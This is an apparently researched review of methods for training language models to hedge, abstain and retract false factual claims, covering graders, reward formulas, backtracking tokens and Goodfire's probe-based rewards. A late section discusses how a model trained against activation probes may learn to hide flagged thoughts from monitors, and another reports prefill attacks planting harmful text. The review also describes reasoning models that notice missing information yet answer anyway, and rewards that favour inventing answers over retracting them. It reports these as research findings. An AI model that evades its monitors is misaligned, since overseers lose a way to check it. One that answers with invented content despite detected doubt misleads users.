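To create the labels, the researchers checked the claims in each step with VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which verifies claims against Google results. They labeled a step reliable if the share of its claims that were supported reached a chosen threshold. GPT-5 rewrote the final answer to remove or weaken anything based on unreliable steps. They then trained the model on the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer together. Smaller models had a second training stage, in which they wrote their own responses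 and learned to match a larger trained model's token probabilities.

Qwen3-8B's average score over five benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 70.6. The score, out of 100, combines the accuracy of claims with the number of supported ones. With only the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 71.8. Abstention training lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 30.2, because a refusal contains no supported claims. For Qwen3-14B, training on rewritten answers without the labels raised the score from 67.5 to 69.7, and adding the labels raised it to 73.1.

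The labels also affected the length of the model's answers, which grew when Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" and shrank when they did the reverse. The Qwen models' answers were already 56% to 63% shorter after training. The score may not reflect all the lost detail, because an answer gets no extra credit for supported claims beyond the expected number.

### When the doubt arrives

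*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence by repeated sampling. One version then writes a matching hedge into the claim, and the other adds a phrase after it. For the lowest confidence band, the added phrase is "It is impossible."

| Method | What the model learns to do with a doubtful claim | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| LoGU | Replace it with a hedge or leave it out | Before the claim |
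| Factuality fine-tuning | Leave it out or refuse the whole answer | Before the claim |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | Mark it in the reasoning, then remove or weaken it | Before the claim reaches the answer |
| Hedge woven into the claim | Express doubt in the same sentence | With the claim |
| Phrase added after the claim | State it, then express doubt | Just after the claim |

Only the last method trains the model to cast doubt on a claim already in its answer. This is close to retraction, but it has the same two limits as An and Xu's "sure" or "unsure" mark. The flag appears in a fixed place, and the model doesn't flag errors it makes consistently. Calibration-Aware Generation trains the model to do something similar within its reasoning, but if the model wrongly labels a false step as reliable, the claim can enter the answer, where it gets no further label.

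In the first stage of LoGU, the edited answers contain no definite claims that the fact-checker judged false, so the model isn't trained to hedge after stating a falsehood as fact. In the second stage, DPO sometimes trains the model to prefer an answer with false claims, because the original answer is ranked above the bad version. But the original answers typically express no doubt, so this doesn't teach retraction either. A trained model might still write "I am not sure where she was born" after falsely writing "Berlin", but the published tests don't measure this.

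### Three versions of a ten-claim answer

Whether reinforcement learning could encourage retraction depends on how the reward treats it. One common approach checks each claim separately. If an answer has $T$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, Song and colleagues calculate

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

Here $P$ is the share of claims that are supported, and $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, set to the median number of claims in answers of that kind.

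*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives it a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a biography makes nine true claims and falsely gives Berlin as the birthplace, and that $K = 10$.

| Version | Supported claims / all claims | Claim-by-claim score | All-or-nothing reward |
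|---|---|---|---|
| False claim left standing | 9 / 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| False claim omitted | 9 / 9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Stated and retracted, if the grader ignores the retraction | 9 / 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Stated and retracted, if the grader drops the withdrawn claim | 9 / 9 | 0.95 | 1 |

A correction can score slightly higher than omission under the first rule. If the biography goes on to give the right city and the grader counts both birthplaces, ten of eleven claims are supported and the score is 0.952, compared with 0.947 for omission. But this depends on $K$, and with $K = 9$ omission scores 1 while the correction still scores 0.952. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) criticises $K$ as a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain, and reports accuracy and the number of supported claims separately.

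### How graders count retractions and hedges

Neither grader has an explicit rule for a retracted claim. VeriScore extracts claims from one sentence at a time, and gives the extractor up to three earlier sentences and at most one later one as context. If the sentence is "She was born in Berlin", the context doesn't include a retraction two sentences later. It does include an immediate retraction, but the context is there to make claims self-contained, for example by identifying who "she" is. The false claim will therefore probably count. The extractor might also treat "she was not born in Berlin" as a separate true claim, which would raise the score in the same way as a correction.

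The all-or-nothing grader receives the full answer, including any retraction. Under the instructions Chen and colleagues publish, an answer containing "anything that contradicts" the evidence should get a low score, but omission isn't an error. The instructions don't mention retraction. Taken literally, they give an answer with a retracted falsehood 0. In practice, the grader might give it 1 because the answer as a whole rejects the claim. Researchers could test this by inserting a false sentence into accurate answers, with and without a retraction, and comparing the rewards.

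Hedges raise a similar problem. For evaluation, the same researchers use a separate prompt that tells the extractor to take claims exactly as stated, and to turn phrases such as "may be" into plain factual claims when documentation or reports discuss them. "She may have been born in Berlin" could then count as false, while "I don't know where she was born" contains no birthplace to check. This grading method rewards giving no answer over giving a doubtful one.

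In UNCLE, both of these hedges would count as uncertain. A claim followed by "I am not sure that is right" probably would too, because the grader gives one label to everything the paragraph says about the birthplace. A retraction can therefore receive credit, but the label doesn't distinguish it from a hedge.

### What each reward reinforces

Chen and colleagues sample eight answers to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose five answers state the false birthplace without correcting it, one states it and then retracts it, and two omit it. If the grader ignores retractions, the two omissions each get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives the omissions an advantage of +1.73 and the other answers −0.58. Training then reduces the probability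 of the answer with the retraction just as it does for the five that never correct the error.

Under this strict reading, the reward is 0 once the model writes "Berlin", whatever comes next. On average, it therefore does not favour a retraction over silence, or even silence over more false claims in Berlin's defence. The claim-by-claim score does penalise a defence, since two further false claims would lower it from 0.90 to 0.82, but it does not reward a bare retraction that the extractor ignores.

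If the all-or-nothing grader does accept retractions, three of the eight answers succeed, and the answers that omit the error and those that retract it all get an advantage of +1.29. This would reinforce retraction if the model already retracts claims sometimes. The grader would also score an answer that retracts an error the same as one that never made it, and rewards designed for retraction have to address this problem.

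The all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct, as assumed earlier, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct 35% of the time, and one with five claims 59% of the time. The main thing counteracting this is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers.

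### Results of the all-or-nothing reward

Qwen3-8B abstained much more often with a suitable penalty. The researchers told it to answer "I don't know" when uncertain and tested it on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The shares of correct answers below are calculated from the published figures.

| | PopQA, before → after | GPQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 8% → 55.2% | 1% → 27.5% |
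| Wrong answers | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
| Right answers | 20% → 18% | 49% → 44% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 22.3% → 40.2% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

The model avoided many wrong answers and gave up few right ones. When told to answer every question, it was about as accurate as before, so it had not lost the facts. It learned to decline because the reward gives an abstention the same credit as a right answer.

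In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The reward favours this selective omission. Chen and colleagues observed that the trained models sometimes acknowledged uncertainty about particular facts in long answers, but did not report how often or count retractions.

Results for long answers were less favourable in other tests. When Luo and colleagues trained with the same reward, Qwen3-8B's average score rose only from 65.6 to 65.8, though Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 61.5 to 68.1. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested five other methods and could not fully reproduce the published results of any. One of these methods gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its released model declined most questions on SimpleQA, and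 its score rose partly because the metric excluded refusals.

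## Training models to take claims back

A reward for a whole answer is rarely higher when the model retracts a false claim than when it leaves the claim out. Developers can target retraction more directly, either with training examples in which a repair follows a false claim or with a reward for the repair itself. Researchers have tried such examples mainly on puzzles and unsafe text. The most detailed test on long factual answers rewarded the repair and relied on separate software to signal when the model should reconsider.

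### Error, signal, repair

A training example for retraction contains a false claim, a signal that something is wrong, and a repair. For the Meitner biography, it could look like this:

| Part | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Lise Meitner was a physicist." | Yes |
| Error | "She was born in Berlin." | No |
| Signal | "That is wrong:" | Yes |
| Repair | "she was born in Vienna." | Yes |

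Leaving the error out of the loss, or masking it, lets the model read "Berlin" without learning to write it. If $x$ is the request and $p$, $e$, $s$ and $r$ are the four parts in order, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, p, e) - \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, p, e, s)$$

The mask removes the term $-\log \pi_\theta(e \mid x, p)$, which would have trained the model to produce the error. The second term, which abstention training lacks, raises the probability of starting a retraction when a false claim is already in the text.

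The theoretical case for masking is stronger than the evidence so far. Diab trained a small model to type a wrong word and delete it, with and without the mask. The masked version's text had a perplexity of 25.6, against 28.5 for the unmasked one. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts a text, so lower is better. But a second run with masking scored 27.5, so much of the gap may be due to chance. Both versions were also equally likely to delete a repeated word. Masking could matter more for facts, since one of Yang and Jia's models lost accuracy after they fine-tuned it on whole responses, including the wrong names.

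The mask also doesn't teach a model when to retract. If every claim in the training data were false, the model could minimise the loss by retracting every claim it made. The data therefore also need true claims followed by ordinary text, preferably on the same subjects as the false ones, so that only the truth of a claim determines whether a retraction follows.

Developers could introduce such examples as early as pretraining. Diab cites work by Ye and colleagues (2025), who pretrained models on erroneous steps followed by corrections and found that this taught the models to fix their mistakes. A model can check a reasoning step against the problem, but it can correct a wrong birthplace only if it knows the right one. Tsui's fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning traces also leaves open whether such training helps models correct factual claims, since the tests were mainly on arithmetic and logic.

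### Tokens that undo text

A retraction in words leaves the false claim in the output. Some methods instead give the model special tokens that remove text, so the reader may never see the error.

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call their version Self-Backtracking. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For each question, the training data included a correct solution and a partial solution that ended with a wrong step and a backtrack token. They masked the wrong step. When the trained model writes the token, software removes the last step and lets the model try again. Accuracy was over 40% higher than after training on correct solutions alone. Some of this gain may come from the search, which explores many continuations and returns the solution to which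 the model assigns the highest probability.

Safety researchers have used similar tokens to replace a single passage. In Sel, Li and colleagues' *BSAFE* (2025), the model writes a backtrack token, repeats the bad passage word for word, writes a replace token and then gives a safe version. The mask covers only the first appearance of the bad passage, because the model has to learn to copy it after the backtrack token. In tests where the researchers wrote the beginning of a toxic passage into the model's turn, ordinary chat models continued it unsafely in 52% to 69% of cases, compared with 6% to 9% for the trained models.

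Repeating the passage is slow, so Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, had the model output the number of tokens to remove. Software then hides those tokens from the user, but they stay in the model's context and still affect everything it writes next. When the researchers planted harmful text in the middle of answers, the attack success rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Supervised examples alone had already cut it to 3–6%, so reinforcement learning added little on this test.

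The reward in that study is still useful as a model for factual retraction, because it penalises unnecessary removals.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes nothing unsafe and removes nothing | +1 |
| Writes something unsafe and leaves it | −1 |
| Removes an unsafe passage and continues well | +1 |
| Removes an unsafe passage and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Removes a harmless passage | −0.5 |

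If a passage is unsafe with probability $p$ and the model is certain to continue well after removing it, removal earns an average reward of $p - 0.5(1-p)$, and leaving the passage earns $(1-p) - p$. Removal is better when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. If only half of the continuations go well, the threshold rises to about 52%. The same form of reward, applied to factual claims, could teach a model to withdraw those that are probably false and keep the rest. A successful repair would score the same as an answer that needed none, but repairs sometimes fail, so the model would still do better on average by avoiding the error.

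Diab's delete key worked well on repeated words but not on plausible wrong ones. The model pressed delete with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87 after a word that repeated the one before it. After a plausible substitute for the right word, the probability was 0.05, about the same as after a correct word (0.04). "Berlin" is a plausible substitute for "Vienna", so a model trained this way would probably leave it in place. The training errors came from nearby text, which made repetition easy to learn. Diab also tried training with plausible errors sampled from GPT-2, but that taught the model little about deleting random or repeated words. Diab's models had at most 300 million parameters and may have been too small to recognise subtler mistakes.

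Diffusion models can remove a token by masking it again. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BackPlay*, left such a model unchanged and trained a small extra network to score each visible token as right or wrong. The network trained on the model's own early errors, placed in a later, more complete version of the text, because some mistakes become apparent only with more context. Removing the lowest-scoring tokens improved the trade-off between speed and quality on maths and code.

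None of these methods was tested on false factual claims. They would also hide the correction from the reader, unlike a retraction in words. If a model wrongly removes "Vienna" and writes "Prague", the reader sees a confident false statement and no sign that the model changed its answer. A retraction in words would show both cities and give the reader a reason to check, though an answer with many such retractions is tiring to read.

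### Using probes to prompt and score retractions

In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire introduced Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards, a training method for factual answers. The study, *Features as Rewards*, used Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. The questions called for long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and people's lives, and the prompt asked for as many specific details as possible. The model therefore committed to many claims, about 64 checkable ones per answer.

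The system works in five steps:

1. Gemma writes an answer. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If this probability reaches 0.7, the software opens a separate session. It shows Gemma the answer so far, attributes it to a student, and tells Gemma that a grader has flagged the claim.
3. Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then writes a short continuation, such as "actually, let me check that" followed by a correction.
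4. During training, a third or fourth probe scores the result, depending on whether it is a correction or a retraction.
5. When the finished system is in use, the software can insert the retraction or correction after the false claim and let Gemma continue the answer.

The second step attributes the model's own claim to someone else, which had raised correction rates in earlier experiments with planted errors. The text that goes into the answer must not reveal this attribution, so a continuation that mentions "the student" earns no reward.

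To build the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and check them by web search. Gemini found 23% of them false. The researchers then showed the untrained Gemma its false claims, again presented as a student's work. Gemma tried to correct 48% of them, defended 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections worked, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim. Because Gemma was much better at retracting than correcting, an equal reward for both would have encouraged it to retract everything.

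The researchers therefore capped the reward for retractions. Leaving aside some upper and lower limits, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}} = p_c, \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,(p_r - \lambda)$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities, according to the probes, that the correction or retraction succeeds. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises whenever more than 40% of the repairs are retractions. If a retraction would succeed with a probability of 0.9 and $\lambda$ is zero, it earns 0.585. A correction then pays better only if its chance of success is above 58.5%, so the model gains by correcting what it knows and retracting what it doesn't.

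Training compares 32 attempts to repair the same claim and reinforces the better ones. Because it compares only repairs, it doesn't reward the model for making an error in order to fix it. The mask in supervised training serves a similar purpose.

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while the researchers estimate that web searches by Gemini would have cost about $344,000. The researchers also compared the probes with Gemma's own written grades, using 256 repairs that the untrained Gemma wrote for each claim. When the reward probes helped to choose a repair, the share of detected false claims that Gemma handled properly rose from 17% to 34%. With the written grades, it rose only to 22%. As in other experiments, the activations held information about errors that the model's explicit judgments did not reflect.

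### The parts of the 58% reduction

With this system, the number of false claims fell by 58%, of which the trained model alone accounts for 10 percentage points. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer, from the published results of three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, with no repairs in its text | 15.8 | 10 points |
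| Trained model, with repairs left in its text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After crediting successful repairs and subtracting harmful ones | 7.4 | 13 points |

The pipeline's own figures help explain the last row. The probes catch 56% of the 9.6 false claims per answer, or about 5.4. The model successfully corrects 22% of those and properly retracts another 36%, for a total of 3.1 claims, about a third of the false claims in the text.

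Withdrawing a third of the remaining false claims adds only 13 points to the reduction, for two reasons. First, the model also withdraws 0.9 true claims per answer that the probes flagged by mistake, which leaves a net gain of 2.2 claims. Second, the reduction is measured against the original 17.5 false claims, not the 9.6 that remain at this stage, and 2.2 divided by 17.5 is about 13%.

The split between the last two parts also depends on the setup. Leaving earlier repairs in the text prevents many errors, so fewer remain for later repairs to fix. When the researchers recorded the repairs separately instead of adding them to the answer, the total reduction was 31%, and repairs contributed about 21 points of that.

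Much of the benefit does not require training. The next table compares three models that use the same detection probes and leave the repairs in the text. The breakdown for the untrained model comes from the study's detailed results.

| Model | Fewer errors without repairs in the text | Effect of repairs on later text | Net effect of repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 0 | 25.9 | 5.4 | 31.3% |
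| After supervised fine-tuning | −1.3 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 39.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.6 | 58.0% |

The system cuts false claims by 31% before any training, and reinforcement learning adds another 27 points. The supervised version learned from repairs that the untrained Gemma had written. Its training steps correspond to about 176,000 examples, almost exactly the number of repairs that Gemini had judged successful, so it apparently learned from good repairs but was still much less effective than reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the supervised version in only one run. They print its first figure as −0.01%, but the other figures imply about −1.3%.

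### How visible corrections affect later claims

The largest part of the reduction comes from claims the model makes after a correction. With repairs in the text, false claims per answer fell from 15.8 to 9.6, while total claims fell only from 63 to 59. Claims not judged false rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.5, so the model wasn't simply writing less. But these include claims Gemini could not verify, which the published results don't separate from true ones. Some invented details may have been replaced by vaguer statements that are hard to check.

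Even poor repairs had this effect. When the untrained Gemma wrote them, it properly corrected or retracted only 21% of the false claims that the probes caught. Later errors still became much less common, which accounted for 26 of the 31 points. Seeing doubt about earlier claims may make a model more careful, or lead it to imitate the style of a careful writer. In a preliminary analysis of a few examples, the model's activations during one repair resembled those during the next, which the researchers interpret as a sign that earlier repairs prime later ones.

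Sinha and colleagues found that a long history of uncorrected errors had the opposite effect, making new errors more likely. Together, the results suggest that how a false claim is handled can affect the rest of the answer more than the claim itself. To find out what causes the improvement, researchers could insert "actually, let me check that" after random true claims and then confirm them. If later errors fell just as much, the expression of doubt would be the cause, whether or not it followed an error.

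Tokens that undo text have a disadvantage here, because software that erases both the false claim and its correction would also remove the example of caution that seems to help later. The system of Sel, Keshava and colleagues might preserve some of that effect, since it hides the removed text from the user but not from the model.

### A model that withdraws whatever the probes flag

The results at different points in training show what the model learned. For the results in the next table, the model wrote one repair per claim, and the researchers left the repairs out of the answer.

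| Training steps | Flagged false claims corrected | Flagged false claims properly retracted | Flagged true claims maintained | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% | 17.5 |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% | 17.5 |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 1% | 16.4 |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% | 15.8 |

Within 60 steps, the model learned to retract half of the false claims that the probes pointed out. It handled about 53% of them properly at that point and 52% at the end, so later training mostly replaced retractions with corrections. The number of false claims in its ordinary writing didn't change during those 60 steps and fell only as the model also learned to correct claims, so learning to retract on request was not enough to reduce them.

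The fourth column is less encouraging, because the untrained model defended 37% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged and the fully trained one defended none. The published reward rules explain this drop, since they give points for successful corrections and retractions but none for maintaining a true claim. Sel, Keshava and colleagues' reward, by contrast, takes off half a point for each unnecessary removal.

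As a result, the probes alone determine which claims the trained model withdraws. At the chosen threshold, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, but the test answers contained many errors, and this share would be lower on more reliable text. The probes wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the true claims. In an answer with 60 claims, three of them false, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give on average 1.7 correct flags and 1.0 wrong ones, so only 62% of withdrawals would be justified.

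In one published example, an answer about contract law used a sculptor named Moreau, apparently invented, who refused to finish a statue as an illustration. The system wrongly flagged the sentence, and the model told the reader that no such sculptor was known.

### Retraction without a prompt

This system doesn't show that the model can retract a claim on its own. Probes select the claim, the model gives a verdict on it when prompted in a separate session, and software inserts the result into the answer as though the model had interrupted itself. The model's part resembles answering a verification question, with the extra information that someone doubts the claim.

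Training might still have made unprompted retractions more common, but the researchers don't report how often the trained model retracted a claim when the probes were off. The 10% drop in false claims shows that training did affect ordinary writing. The trained model's next-token probabilities differed from the original's by 24% to 31% more on false claims than on supported ones, although the amount varied widely between answers. This is consistent with the model avoiding some errors before it writes them. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so training probably didn't fill the model's ordinary writing with self-corrections.

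The missing count would be easy to get. Researchers could let both versions of Gemma write without probes, search for retractions, and check whether each one followed a false claim. Goodfire has published full answers from its evaluation, including some with the repairs kept separate, so part of the evidence may already be available.

### Repairs that go wrong

The model did not properly repair 42% of the false claims that the probes caught. In some cases it rejected more than the false claim. It had cited a paper on Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, with the wrong conference and the wrong list of authors. When it retracted the citation, it said that it didn't recognise the algorithm. In another answer it had invented the people in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxation, and when retracting this it suggested that the case itself might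 not exist. These retractions responded to a real error but introduced a worse one. The formula for the overall reduction has no separate term for this damage, so the new falsehood would count only if Gemini identified it as a claim in the answer.

About 3% of answers with repairs left in the text broke down altogether. In one, about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real case, the model corrected a detail, then wrongly said it had never heard of the case. It kept returning to the case and retracting what it had said. Repeated flags may have caused these retractions, or the model may have been imitating its earlier ones. The study doesn't distinguish between the two.

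The researchers expect a stronger model, and training with repairs already in the text, to solve this. Such training seems important because theirs rewarded each repair in a separate session and never taught the model how to continue after one. The breakdown also shows that a retraction is itself a commitment. Once the model has written that it doesn't know a case, the rest of the answer has to continue from that statement, whether or not it is true.

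### One grader for training and testing

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the claims used to train the detection probes and graded the repairs used to train the reward probes. It then judged the final results with the same prompts. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of repair, the probes will learn to reward it, the model will learn to write it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

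The published examples suggest one place where this could matter. Gemini classified seven of 20 randomly chosen repairs as successful corrections, and most of the seven replaced an invented detail with a general statement. In one, the model had named a perfumer who supposedly worked for the company Natura. The repair replaced this with a statement that he was not known there and a description of the company's use of Brazilian ingredients. In another, a remark about common causes of blood loss replaced a made-up traffic accident. Both repairs remove a falsehood, but neither supplies a specific fact, as "Vienna" does for Meitner's birthplace. By the definitions used here, they are closer to retractions than to corrections.

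A test with a different grader, or with questions whose answers are already known, would show how much the 58% depends on Gemini's standards. The comparison between systems is more reliable than the exact figure because Gemini graded them all the same way, although only the trained models had learned from repairs that Gemini approved.

### The risk of training against probes

Using probes as a reward could also make them less useful as monitors. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a model penalised for bad thoughts that a detector finds in its activations may learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses. A reply to another post, *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, argues that interpretability tools should serve as a held-out test of whether a model is safe. Such a test is less informative if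 the model has been trained to pass it.

Two features of Goodfire's method reduce this risk. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the repairs, so the model in training can change those activations only by writing different text. Goodfire also never rewarded the model for lowering the detection probes' scores. When the repairs stayed out of the text, those probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards, so there is little sign that the model learned to evade them. With repairs in the text, they caught only 56% after training, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to detect.

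The model could still learn to write repairs that score well on the reward probes without being correct. Gemini's grades improved during training, which is evidence against this, but Gemini had also supplied the labels for those probes. The researchers acknowledge that more training could change the result. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* identifies the main danger as training on every reliable monitoring method, which would leave none for an independent check. For factual claims, at least, developers can check answers outside the model, for example by looking up where Meitner was born.

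## Changing course while reasoning and in deployed assistants

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chatbots often hide or summarise this text, which is called a reasoning trace. A model asked where Lise Meitner was born might write in its trace, "Berlin? No, she studied in Vienna and I think she was born there too," and then answer "Vienna," so a user who is shown only the answer never sees the false claim.

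The visible answer still depends on the whole reasoning trace, including any claims the model dropped. The model can drop a false claim before answering only if the claim comes up in the trace. If "Berlin" first appears in the second sentence of the visible biography, the model has to retract it in the visible text, just as a model that doesn't reason would.

The end of a reasoning trace has the most influence on the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), two Qwen3 models scored within 2 points of their usual accuracy when given only the last line of a trace, and lost 2.9 to 8.5 points when that line was missing. They also often copied a wrong conclusion that the researchers wrote into the trace. A retraction halfway through a trace is therefore unlikely to help unless the model's conclusion reflects it.

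### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions, although a model that reasons has more opportunity to notice that it can't answer. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models on which those were built. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer.

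Longer reasoning didn't help either. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) similarly reports that prompting models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to think first lowered their abstention recall on questions about a robot's surroundings.

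Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is a training reward for definite answers. The models often expressed doubt in their traces but still gave a definite answer. Some of this doubt may be routine, though, and not a sign that the model had noticed a problem. When the researchers counted doubt in the trace as abstention, precision fell, especially for a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

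Newer results support the main finding. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models from six families abstained less reliably than people and the models' ordinary chat versions. The 83 people in the analysis took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the reasoning trace but kept reasoning long after that.

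### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured detection and abstention separately. Another model read each trace and judged whether the reasoning model had recognised that information was missing. The researchers then checked whether the final answer was an abstention. They also trained two models on questions with missing information, using ordinary reinforcement learning.

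| Model | Abstained before training | Abstained after training | Noticed the gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 52.7% | 64.7% |

Training made both models abstain much more, but each still detected more gaps than it acted on, which is another mismatch between monitoring and control.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model begin its trace with a verdict on whether the question is answerable. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop and abstain. With this method, the share of noticed gaps that led the model to abstain rose to nearly 100%.

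The method moves the decision to the start, and its published reward discourages the model from changing that decision later. The reward has one part for following the format, one for acting consistently with the verdict, and one for the right outcome, which counts only if the other two conditions hold. The totals below leave out a length adjustment of at most 0.1.

| Reply to a question with missing information | Format | Consistency | Outcome | Total |
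|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges it unanswerable and abstains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Judges it answerable and invents an answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Judges it answerable, notices the gap later and abstains | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that has wrongly committed to calling a problem "answerable" gets a higher reward for inventing an answer than for retracting that claim. This incentive may do little harm on short problems with an obvious gap, but it would teach the wrong behavior to a model that discovers its mistake partway through.

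### Training on the model's own detours

Li and Gu, two of the same researchers, later took a different approach in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), training models on a single question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The question gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. Before training, Qwen3-4B recognised the missing information in nearly four-fifths of the unanswerable test questions. It answered 42.7% of those anyway, which is roughly a third of all the unanswerable questions.

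The method relies on the fact that the model abstains more when told that it may. Let $c$ be a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The model writes a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens to the question $x$ without the instruction, and training minimises the average of

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

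Here $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. At every token, training moves the model's probabilities towards those the frozen copy produces with the instruction in its context.

Unlike in ordinary supervised abstention training, the model writes the reply itself, so the loss covers positions that come after it has invented a missing rate. If the frozen copy would retract the rate at that point, the trained model learns to retract it too. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B after ten training steps.

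| Version | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: right answer | Answerable: wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| After training, no instruction | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

After training on a payphone question with a missing rate, the share of recognised gaps that the model overrode fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. A probe trained on the original model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training, so the model probably learned to act on information it already had. Training on the same question with the rate restored didn't improve abstention.

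The size of the gain also depended on which question was used. Li and Gu tried six other unanswerable questions. Four raised overall accuracy from 66.9% to between 82% and 84%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone question, and the other two made little difference.

It is less clear whether the method would help with a wrong birthplace, which a model can't detect by rereading the question. Li and Gu acknowledge that for subtle factual errors, where neither the activations nor the instructed copy shows uncertainty, developers would need a stronger teacher or a way to look facts up. The tests also scored only final answers, so they don't show how the model behaves after stating something false to the user.

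Tsvilodub and colleagues instead changed the reward to penalise reasoning that continues after the model has determined whether information is missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and traces became 44% shorter. They trained and tested on different questions from the same two benchmarks, so the gain could be smaller on other benchmarks. Such gains call for caution because, in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, simple classifiers that saw only the question's wording predicted when to abstain as well as the paper's fine-tuned models did. There is no reason to expect a model that has learned to recognise suspicious wording to get better at spotting its own false claims.

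### When to stop a solution that is going wrong

Software can also watch a model as it writes and stop it. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat this as a decision made again at every token. The quantity to estimate is the chance that the final answer will be correct, given the question and everything written so far:

$$V_t = P(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

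A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The developer assigns abstaining a value $r$ between 0 and 1, and this value might reflect the benefit of passing the question to a person. The software stops the model as soon as $V_t$ falls below $r$.

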